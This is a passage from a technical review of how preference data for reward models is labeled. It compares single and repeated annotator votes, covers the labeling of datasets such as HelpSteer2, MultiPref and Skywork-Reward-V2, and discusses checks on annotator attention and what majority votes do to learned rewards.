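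In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the language model Llama-3 8B on questions with two possible answers. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak label from a much smaller language model. They trained Llama-3 8B first on weak labels, then on correct labels for other items.

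On average over five tasks, it was best to buy only weak labels with $64 or less, a combination of weak and correct labels with $256 to $512, and only correct labels with $1,024 or more. A separate analysis of three tasks gives the accuracy of the best combination at each budget. The last column is calculated from the prices.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak | Share of money spent on weak labels |
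|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The boundaries are approximate, since the best combination at $1,025 still included some weak labels. They also depend on the model being trained. When Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on a set of exam questions, ten correct labels were enough for 92% accuracy, so they found no budget at which weak labels helped. Models in 2026 are more capable, and for tasks they already understand, the range of budgets in which weak labels help may be even smaller.

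The experiment gives an early result on how to divide money between cheap and accurate labels. It doesn't show whether several cheap human labels on one item can replace an accurate one, because its cheap labels came from a model and each item had only one cheap label.

Later work examines where accurate labels are needed. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses an AI model to label most items and buys expert labels where the model is least certain, with a statistical guarantee on the overall labeling error. *Good Enough?* (2025), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, found that accurate labels were essential for models used directly after training. They mattered much less for pretraining, because later fine-tuning made up for the errors. A project that pretrains and then fine-tunes a model may therefore benefit more from using its accurate labels for fine-tuning.

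## How preference datasets for reward models have been labeled

Four papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describe how the companies labeled their early preference data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) covers OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) covers the rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's data, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes Meta's.

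Several later datasets have more labels per pair. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built HelpSteer2 at Nvidia. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced MultiPref in *Hybrid Preferences*, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced Community Alignment in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*.

| Dataset | Size | Labels per pair | Annotators | Agreement | How labels are combined |
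|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | About 65,000 pairs | Usually 1 | Contractors | 72% between annotators | Not needed |
| InstructGPT | About 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 answers each | Mostly 1 | About 40 contractors | 73% between annotators | Not needed |
| Anthropic | About 160,000 pairs | 1 | Crowd workers | 63% with researchers | Not needed |
| Llama 2 | About 1.4 million pairs | Not reported | Paid annotators | Not reported | Not reported |
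| HelpSteer2 | About 10,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | Over 1,000 people in the United States | Reported after removing outliers | Average of the three closest ratings |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs | 4 | Two ordinary workers and two experts per pair | Disagreement on over 30% of pairs | All four labels published |
| Community Alignment | About 200,000 comparisons | At least 10 on over 2,500 prompts | Over 3,000 people in five countries | Disagreement is the object of study | Individual labels published |

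### Why the early datasets have one label per pair

For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several sources, including the current model, an earlier version of it and the summary written by a person. Annotators saw two summaries at a time and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these choices. In the usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

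probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that 73% of judgments will favor A.

On part of their data, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, while the majority of three annotators agreed with them on 77%. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could label as many comparisons as possible.

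The gain is close to what the voting formula predicts. If annotators and researchers all have the same accuracy and err independently, 72% agreement implies an accuracy of p = 0.83, and a majority of three should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. But the numbers would be the same if careful readers split 83 to 17 on each pair, so the gain doesn't prove that voting removed errors.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor because of cost. They acknowledged that labeling each comparison several times could show where contractors disagree, and so where no single model would satisfy everyone.

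Anthropic had crowd workers converse with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The worker who labeled the replies had also written the prompt and knew what they wanted from the answer. A second annotator would have had to read the whole conversation and guess what the worker wanted. Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. If researchers and workers were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right with probability p of about 0.75. That is low enough for voting among several annotators to help considerably, provided the disagreement came from errors.

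Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure." Touvron and colleagues chose pairs over more complicated formats mainly to get the widest variety of prompts, which is the argument for labeling more items. The ratings gave them some information about how clear each choice was without a second annotator. But one person's rating doesn't show whether other people would agree, because someone can strongly prefer one answer in a pair that divides other people.

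### Ranking several answers to one prompt

InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of m answers contains m × (m − 1) / 2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties. An annotator comparing 36 pairs with no answers in common would have to read 72 answers instead of nine.

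The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers contain less information than 36 independent choices. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third comparison adds no information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, compared with 36 bits for 36 independent choices. An annotator who overlooks a false statement in the best-looking answer may also get all eight of its pairs wrong.

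The overlap also caused a problem in training. Each of nine answers appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model saw the same answers again and again, and it overfitted, or learned the particular training answers too closely, in a single pass through the data. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses:

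loss for one prompt = −(the average, over its pairs, of the log of the probability that the preferred answer wins)

This gives each prompt the same weight whether it has six pairs or 36. It is also faster, because the model processes each answer only once.

Ranking is still single labeling, since one person supplies one judgment on each pair. It reduces the reading per pair but concentrates the data on fewer prompts. An annotator who has time to read eight answers can either rank two sets of four, which gives 12 pairs from two prompts, or judge four separate pairs from four prompts. Meta emphasized varied prompts, which is a reason to choose the four separate pairs. Ranking makes more sense when good prompts are scarce or take a long time to read, such as when every answer summarizes the same long document.

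### Three to five ratings, without the outliers

HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. Three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three differed widely, which is a simple form of adaptive relabeling. The difference between two answers' ratings determines the pair's preference label.

Wang and colleagues averaged only the three ratings closest to one another, so that one careless rating would not distort the result. They also dropped items on which the annotators still disagreed too much. A follow-up by Nvidia researchers, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), applied similar rules to direct comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extended the approach to more than 40,000 pairs, including programming tasks and several languages.

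If five people rate an answer 0, 1, 1, 4 and 4, the plain average is 2, but averaging only the three closest ratings (0, 1 and 1) gives 0.67, which rounds to 1. Dropping the two high ratings improves the label if those raters missed a factual error, but it removes one side of a real disagreement if the answer is a joke that some readers enjoy and others don't.

Keeping only the three most similar of five votes also makes agreement look better than it was. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of about 0.88 after this selection (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). When a question has two possible answers, at least three of five votes always match, so this selection would produce perfect agreement even if all five people guessed. Agreement after such a selection can't be compared with the 72% or 73% in OpenAI's unselected data.

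### Ordinary workers, experts and many raters

In MultiPref, two ordinary crowd workers and two people with relevant expertise judged each pair, so its 10,000 pairs required about 40,000 labels. This design lets researchers compare the two groups. Expertise probably matters if the experts regularly agree with each other and disagree with the crowd workers. If disagreement is as common within each group as between them, paying more for experts won't remove it.

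With only two people from each group, comparisons between the groups are meaningful for categories of prompts but not for individual pairs. Four votes can also tie, which happens 37.5% of the time on a pair that divides people evenly. MultiPref includes every individual label, so researchers can exclude ties, use the majority label where there is one, or train on the share of votes for each response.

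Community Alignment has many more raters on part of its data, with at least ten people judging the answers to each of more than 2,500 prompts. Its annotators, who live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, saw four answers to each prompt and chose the best. Each choice gives three pairs, because the chosen answer beats each of the other three, but the order of those three remains unknown.

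Zhang and colleagues wanted data for studying how preferences differ between people and for building models that serve more than one group. Ten people are easier to compare when they all answer the same prompt, because otherwise a difference in their choices may come from the prompts. The design therefore repeats some prompts across people and includes many others for variety, without paying for ten labels on every pair.

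### Human labels cost more than the answers

Published prices help explain why single labeling became common. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) cite a price of $0.67 per human preference label from Google Cloud's annotation service. They paid $0.0011 for a preference label from GPT-4o, about one six-hundredth as much, and $0.0023 for a GPT-4o solution to a school math problem.

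At those prices, two generated answers cost less than half a cent, and if the prompt is free, the cost ratio c is about 0.007. Under the formula for estimating a mean, a second label is the better use of money only if c times the ratio of within-item to between-item variance exceeds 2. The variance within items would have to be about 290 times the variance between them, which is implausible. The formula doesn't describe the training of a reward model, but it shows that the cost of items is almost no reason to repeat labels, so a developer's reason has to be noise, disagreement or a shortage of suitable prompts.

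The calculation would change if answers were expensive to produce. For example, if an AI agent needs hours of computing to produce each of two solutions to a programming task, producing the pair may cost more than judging it.

At $0.67 per label, labeling 1.4 million pairs once would cost about $940,000, and two more labels on every pair would add almost $1.9 million. The amount Meta actually paid isn't public.

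### Skywork-Reward-V2: checking labels that already exist

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million already labeled preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, selected 26 million, and used them to train eight reward models. Language models had written prompts or answers in more than 99% of the pairs and had also produced many of the labels.

People checked only a small part of this collection. A language model first described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge it. The annotators could use search engines and leading chatbots, and had to use a search engine for factual claims, but they could not leave the decision to a chatbot.

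The researchers then extended the human judgments to more pairs in eight rounds:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labeled by language models.
2. Test it on the pairs that people have verified.
3. For each verified pair, retrieve similar unverified ones: eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer, and fewer the more confident it was in the right one.
4. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs as examples. Each model answers more than once, and the program combines the answers.

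The method adds four new pairs for a correct prediction with a probability of 0.6, but only one for a correct prediction with a probability of 0.9. It therefore adds more new items where the reward model is weak, and it repeats machine labels because they cost little. After these rounds produced about a million pairs, the researchers processed the remaining tens of millions without human labelers. They kept an existing label if the reward model agreed with it, and otherwise used language models to decide. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check.

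### Fewer than 20 annotators

The Skywork project had fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, who worked without pay. Labeling a pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. The team completed about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues say that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The weekly pace implies about 80,000 to 120,000, which would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000 at the stated prices. The two figures are compatible, but the weekly pace is probably the better basis for budgeting a similar project.

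Their budgeting example also exceeds its budget. With $50,000, they suggest spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, and the other $25,000 on 500,000 machine labels at $0.05 each plus automatic checks of several million pairs at $0.01 each. The machine labels alone would use up the second $25,000, and checking three million more pairs would cost another $30,000.

### Curated against uncurated pairs

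To measure the value of checking, the researchers trained reward models on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data didn't improve the model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.8% of the curated collection (about 290,000 pairs), beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

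Scores rose further when the researchers reversed the labels of the discarded pairs, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one, and added these pairs to the training data. Many of the original labels must therefore have been wrong by the benchmarks' standards.

A smaller experiment measured the contributions of people and language models separately. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the language models similar examples that people had verified raised the score by 0.9 points over filtering with language models alone.

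The researchers also varied how much help the human annotators had:

| What the annotators could use | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model, no new pairs | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the descriptions and instructions for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Annotators checked a different set of pairs in each condition, and the sets could differ by up to 0.6 points before any checking. The gain of 0.4 is therefore too small to interpret, but the gain of 3.2 is large enough. Better tools for a single judgment made a large difference, and three people voting without a search engine might have made the same factual errors.

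These results are strong evidence against adding unchecked pairs from public collections but weaker evidence against single human labels, because errors in machine labels tend to be systematic, whereas some of a crowd worker's errors are slips. The experiments also didn't hold spending constant. A human check on a pair that already has a label is in effect a second judgment, and the researchers didn't compare it with spending the same money on a first human label for a new pair.

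### Who decides what the correct preference is

Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured how often other labeling methods matched their human-verified labels.

| Labeling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without chatbots or similar tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with the most similar human labels as examples | 93% | 84% |

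The comparison gives the models in the last two rows an advantage because their guidance was based on the reference labels. People had produced those labels with help from chatbots and detailed written guidelines. The figures show that language models can imitate this team's decisions well, but not that they judge better than an independent group of people would.

The team also prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded a pair if the annotator couldn't tell which answer was better. They acknowledge that these guidelines reduce flexibility and may miss minority preferences. The method suits developers who want consistent labels, but Community Alignment's approach is a better fit for learning how people differ.

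### Testing annotators instead of correcting labels

Repeating a few labels to find careless annotators is cheaper than repeating every label. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, repeating 100 of them adds 10% to the cost, whereas collecting three labels for every pair would triple it.

The usual method is to have an expert check a sample. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this works badly for preferences. In their model, an annotator pays attention to a share a of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. If a share h of people prefers one of the two answers, and the expert's choice is a random draw from the same population, then

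agreement with the expert = 1/2 + 2 × a × (h − 1/2)²

On a pair that divides people 60 to 40, a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, while someone who always flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. The expert therefore learns almost nothing from such a pair about whether an annotator is paying attention.

The researchers propose showing the annotator some pairs twice instead. If attentive annotators change their answer on a share d/2 of the pairs, then

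agreement with their own earlier label = 1/2 + a × (1 − d) / 2

This doesn't depend on how the population divides. The next table shows the results of both formulas for an annotator who is always attentive and one who is attentive 80% of the time. The last column gives the approximate number of pairs needed to tell them apart with a 5% risk of misjudging either one.

| Type of check | Agreement if always attentive | Agreement if attentive 80% of the time | Pairs needed |
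|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, pairs that divide people 60–40 | 52.0% | 51.6% | 170,000 |
| Expert, pairs that divide people 80–20 | 68.0% | 64.4% | 1,900 |
| Expert, pairs that divide people 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| Same annotator again, d = 0.1 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 110 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, for three of four real datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to reach a reasonable error rate. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the test has access to how people's preferences divide on every pair. The fourth dataset, an earlier Skywork collection, required far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

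The advantage of repeated pairs depends on d, the rate at which attentive annotators change their answer. This may well be higher when two answers are almost equally good. If attentive annotators change their answer on a quarter of the pairs, the test needs about 860 repeated pairs, which is no longer cheap. The model also assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will agree perfectly with their earlier labels and pass. Reversing the order of the two answers the second time would catch people who always click on the left, but not those who choose by length.

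### Planted questions

Golden questions are planted items whose answers are already known. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have certain answers and look like ordinary items, and that a project needs from a few tens to about a hundred of them. An annotator who flips a coin on every pair has less than one chance in 1,000 of getting all ten of ten golden questions right. But one who flips a coin on only 20% of pairs will get all ten right about 35% of the time, so detecting occasional carelessness takes more questions. A small set is also easier for annotators to recognize and share.

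To find suitable questions, the researchers scored all the pairs with an existing reward model and selected those with the most certain predictions. On most of the six datasets they tested, the most certain tenth of predictions matched the human label more than 90% of the time. They recommend that experts then review the selected pairs.

The researchers tested these questions with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Some of the planted questions looked like ordinary pairs, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option." For each kind, the researchers compared annotators who answered every planted question correctly with those who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the remaining pairs was larger for the ordinary-looking questions, so those questions identified careful annotators better, though 90 people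 is a small sample.

Easy questions measure attention rather than judgment, so an annotator may answer all of them correctly and still be unable to spot a subtle error in a computer program. Choosing the questions with a reward model also brings the model's biases into the test. If the model is confidently wrong about a type of answer and no expert notices, the project will penalize the annotators who are right.

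Annotators may respond strategically when their pay depends on the results of either kind of check. A fixed bonus for passing a threshold gives them reason to work just hard enough to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared this with a bonus that rises in proportion to the score, measuring how much a company loses because it can't observe effort directly. The loss shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) under the fixed bonus and as 1/n under the proportional one, where n is the number of checked items. Four times as many checks therefore cut the loss to about a quarter under the proportional bonus, but only to slightly less than half under the fixed one.

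### When every user has a different prompt

Chatbot users also provide preference labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that a company can't plant test questions or repeat pairs in this setting, because users choose their own prompts and have no obligation to answer twice.

They suggest drawing the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability w, then a user who is attentive on a share a of comparisons chooses it with probability

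1/2 + a × (w − 1/2)

At w = 0.6, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 60% of the time and a careless one 50%. Telling these two users apart with a 5% chance of misclassifying either one takes about 270 comparisons, so the method works best for frequent users. The company can then discard the labels of users who seem careless.

The calculation requires a good estimate of w, the probability that an attentive user prefers the stronger model. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with w = 0.6 or attentive only 20% of the time with w = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating w from a few tens of pairs labeled by experts, but with 50 pairs the standard error is about 0.07, and 0.6 is only 0.1 above chance. The method would also underestimate the attentiveness of someone who carefully reads both answers and prefers the weaker model's style.

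### What the laboratories disclose

The detailed descriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic in the opening table date from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave no details of how the company built its training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) mentioned data-labeling services and paid contractors, but not how many people judged each pair. Raghavendra and colleagues note that the developers of leading models don't usually publish what they pay for human labels.

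Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies still collect one label per pair or have found that repeated labeling is worth the money. Most of the public evidence comes from datasets that researchers released for others to use. These researchers have an additional reason to collect several labels per pair, because others may want to study the disagreement among labelers.

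## What repeated votes on a preference pair add to a reward model

When annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, the split can show how close the answers are. In the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards (the scores that the reward model gives the answers) determine the probability h that a randomly chosen person prefers A to B. The difference between them is the log-odds of that preference:

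reward of A − reward of B = log(h / (1 − h))

If two responses have equal rewards, people split evenly between them. A difference of 0.85 gives a 70–30 split, so three votes in ten should go to the lower-reward response even if nobody makes a mistake. A difference of 2.2 gives a 90–10 split. This calculation assumes that each vote is a random draw from the population. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe that assumption as widespread but seldom stated.

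### One more vote on an old pair or a new one

Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as correctness and length, and the reward model has to learn the weights. Let d be the list of differences between A's features and B's. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely the data determine the weights. For one vote it is

information = h × (1 − h) × d dᵀ

where d dᵀ is a table of the products of all the entries in d. The factor h × (1 − h) is 0.25 for an even split, 0.21 at 70–30 and 0.09 at 90–10. Information from independent votes adds up, so K votes on one pair give K times this matrix, while K different pairs give the sum of K different matrices.

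The K votes on one pair determine only one combination of weights. If A and B are equally long and differ only in correctness, a hundred votes will show how much people value correctness but not how much they value length.

The same happens with separate rewards for each answer. Suppose a developer can collect 12 votes on four answers to one prompt, A to D, that are all about equally good. If all 12 votes compare A with B, the standard error of their reward difference is about 0.58, but the developer learns nothing about C and D. Four votes each on A–B, B–C and C–D place all four answers on one scale, with a standard error of 1.0 for each of those differences and 1.7 for A–D.

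When pairs are drawn at random, every vote adds the same information on average, whatever K is. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a fixed number of labels gives equal precision at any K if the project keeps every label and the link function is correct. But their result assumes a very large number of items. With fewer pairs, repeated votes can leave some weights almost undetermined, and a reward model built on a language model has many weights.

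A few votes also give a poor estimate of a single pair's reward difference. With five votes on a 70–30 pair, the standard error is about 0.98, which is larger than the difference itself.

### How a majority vote stretches the rewards

If 70% of people prefer A, the true reward difference is log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. A majority of five people prefers A with probability 0.837, so a reward model trained on such majorities learns a difference of log(0.837 / 0.163), or 1.64, which is nearly double the true one.

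| Share of people who prefer A | True reward difference | Learned from votes of three | Learned from votes of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

Scaling up every reward does no harm if the developer only uses the rewards to pick the best of several answers, because the order stays the same. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the model changes more based on the same opinions.

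A stronger penalty can undo most of the stretching but not all of it, because larger differences are stretched more. Majority votes of five multiply small differences by about 1.9 and a difference of 2.2 by almost 2.2. Training on single votes, or on all the votes separately, avoids the stretching.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained reward models on a fixed number of human votes while varying the number of votes per pair. A team could run one with MultiPref's existing data, comparing one vote on each of 10,000 pairs with four votes on each of 2,500.

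*ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method for learning how strongly people prefer an answer, builds the first of these training sets. For each pair, it draws one of MultiPref's four votes at random to imitate ordinary data collection. About 26% of the votes in its version of the data were ties, which it discards. A project that collects one vote per pair and drops ties could lose about a quarter of its pairs. A second vote on those pairs might have shown which answer people lean toward.

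Comparisons between datasets can't replace this experiment. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' tests on seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward averaged 71.6 and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averaged 71.2. Nvidia, which made the first model, collected the repeated ratings in HelpSteer2. The small difference can't be attributed to repetition, though, because Nvidia's model is more than twice as large, the two had different training methods, and both had HelpSteer2 data in their training, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverging Preferences*.

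Without a direct test, the case for repeated votes has to rest on uses that single votes can't serve as well.

### Separating near-ties from clear wins

Suppose half of all pairs split people 50–50 and the other half split them 90–10. Five votes are unanimous on 6% of the 50–50 pairs and 59% of the 90–10 pairs, so 90% of unanimous results come from 90–10 pairs. Of the 3–2 results, 89% come from 50–50 pairs. Five votes separate these two groups well, but pairs in between are harder to classify. A 70–30 pair gets a unanimous result 17% of the time and a 3–2 result 44% of the time.

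A project can use the vote counts to drop close pairs or give them less weight. This makes sense if it trains on majority answers, because chance decides the majority when votes are about evenly split. If it trains on the share of votes, dropping close pairs discards useful information, because an even split trains the model to give both answers the same reward.

Several recent methods train on vote shares. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the votes in four datasets into soft labels, and for MultiPref it counts a tie as half a vote for each answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses only datasets in which at least two annotators or reward models judged every answer, because its method requires an estimate of how much they disagree. This excludes datasets in which many annotators each rated separate items.

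### Graded preferences from one annotator

A project can also ask one annotator how much better answer A is than answer B. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, worked out when such grades help. They convert each grade to a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie, and assume that the average grade for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A. They then train the reward model on these numbers with the usual cross-entropy loss.

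Under this assumption, finer grades have the same average as yes-or-no votes but vary less. On a 70–30 pair, a single vote has a variance of 0.21. If annotators instead choose between "tie" (0.5) and "better" (1), an average of 0.7 requires 60% ties, and the variance falls to 0.06. One such grade is as precise as the average of 3.5 votes.

Replacing yes-or-no votes with finer grades provably never increases Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. The average of K votes is also a graded label, so this result supports collecting several votes on each pair if the number of pairs stays the same. It doesn't establish whether those votes are worth more than new pairs.

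To test the theory, Liu, Pan and colleagues used a large reward model to score the roughly 80,000 pairs in a Skywork dataset and converted the scores into simulated preferences. They trained two small language models on the same pairs with different kinds of feedback, five times each. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The second column gives the number of ordinary votes that would be as precise as each kind of feedback, calculated for a 70–30 pair.

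| Feedback | Equivalent votes on a 70–30 pair | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 3.5 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 10.5 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact preference share | Unlimited | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Three grades produced most of the improvement, but the four kinds of feedback differed by less than one percentage point on held-out pairs from the Skywork data.

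The simulation is favorable to five-point grades because a grade can be worth ten votes only if the annotator knows fairly accurately how the population would split. Real annotators know only their own opinion. The researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. This asks annotators to predict other people's preferences, and they may share the same wrong idea of what others like.

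Still, a grade takes little longer to give than a vote, and developers don't always use the grades they have. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded pairs with weaker preferences. In a second experiment with 32,768 pairs, making a quarter of them ties raised Gemma's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9%, but larger shares of ties lowered it to slightly below 83.2%. The results for Llama followed no clear pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how many close pairs a project should keep.

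### What a reward model learns from mixed groups

A single reward per answer can't represent the preferences of people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that influences a vote but is missing from the model's input "hidden context," such as the annotator's identity.

A Bradley-Terry model trained on preference votes provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any answer any reward, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

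A Borda ranking, which orders answers by their average vote share, can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the vote against both B and C, for an average of 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore puts B above A, although most people prefer A. More votes on A and B would only confirm the 60–40 split.

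The ranking also doesn't reflect how much a choice matters to people. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a federal aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. If 80% of users find the information slightly annoying and 20% depend on it, the reward difference is 1.39 in favor of leaving it out. Using the majority of five votes as the label would raise the difference to 2.79, so the minority's interest would count for even less.

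Repeated votes from different people can reveal a split in preferences, such as 80–20, but not how strongly each side feels. Repeated choices by the same person can show this if people choose more consistently when they care more, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many times each user must compare the same two models on the same task before a developer can rank models by average benefit to users, assuming no limit on the number of users or tasks.

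One vote per user may not be enough, as a small example shows. Suppose 80% of users prefer A by 0.75 and 20% prefer B by 4. B is better on average by 0.2, but A wins 54.7% of single votes. A population in which everyone has the same slight preference for A could also produce 54.7%, so collecting single votes from more users can't distinguish the two populations. A second vote from each user can distinguish them if people judge afresh each time, because users would repeat their first choice 64% of the time in the mixed population and 50% of the time in the uniform one.

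A project needs several votes from each known group to find disagreement between them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared MultiPref's crowd workers with its experts and found that their majority labels differed on a substantial number of pairs, but each group cast only two votes per pair. If opinion in both groups were split the same way, 70–30, their two-vote results would still differ on 58% of pairs and have opposite winners on 9%. Groups have to disagree more often than this before the difference is evidence that expertise affects the labels.

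### How reward models treat disputed pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators chose different answers and at least one had a clear preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of the disagreement, allowing several per pair. The table shows the most common causes.

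| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most disagreements therefore had an understandable reason, but the list has no category for careless votes. Its "Errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may miss or consider unimportant. A reader can usually find a difference in length or format to explain a vote, so the study probably underestimates carelessness.

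The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these datasets, using either the majority answer for each pair or every vote separately. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority answers gave the preferred answer an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every vote. The calculation above predicts this stretching. The models' accuracies were similar, at 66.3% and 64.8% respectively, and with 500 test pairs the difference could be due to chance.

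Neither model identified disputed pairs better than guessing. Their AUC scores on this task were between 0.44 and 0.49 on the two datasets, where 0.5 is guessing. A model that predicted average ratings on HelpSteer2 showed the same weakness. It gave the two answers a rating gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. Training on every vote should in principle produce small differences for pairs that divide people, but the models did not identify those pairs from the text.

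Zhang, Wang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts both an average reward for each answer and how much opinions of it vary. Its AUC for finding disputed pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy. A similar model that predicted the full distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. They argue that such a model costs less than collecting several votes on every pair. But it needed repeated votes for training, and its AUC is low enough that it is a poor substitute for asking people when it matters whether a particular pair is disputed.

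One vote per pair can be enough to reveal some conflicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model of this kind on Anthropic's single-labeled data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model identified answers on which the two goals conflicted. Penalizing those answers made the reward model less likely to favor responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. However, when Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried the same approach on MultiPref, its AUC was only 0.55 and its accuracy was 53.3%. Conflicts between two broad instructions may be easier to detect than differences in taste.

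### Choosing more informative pairs

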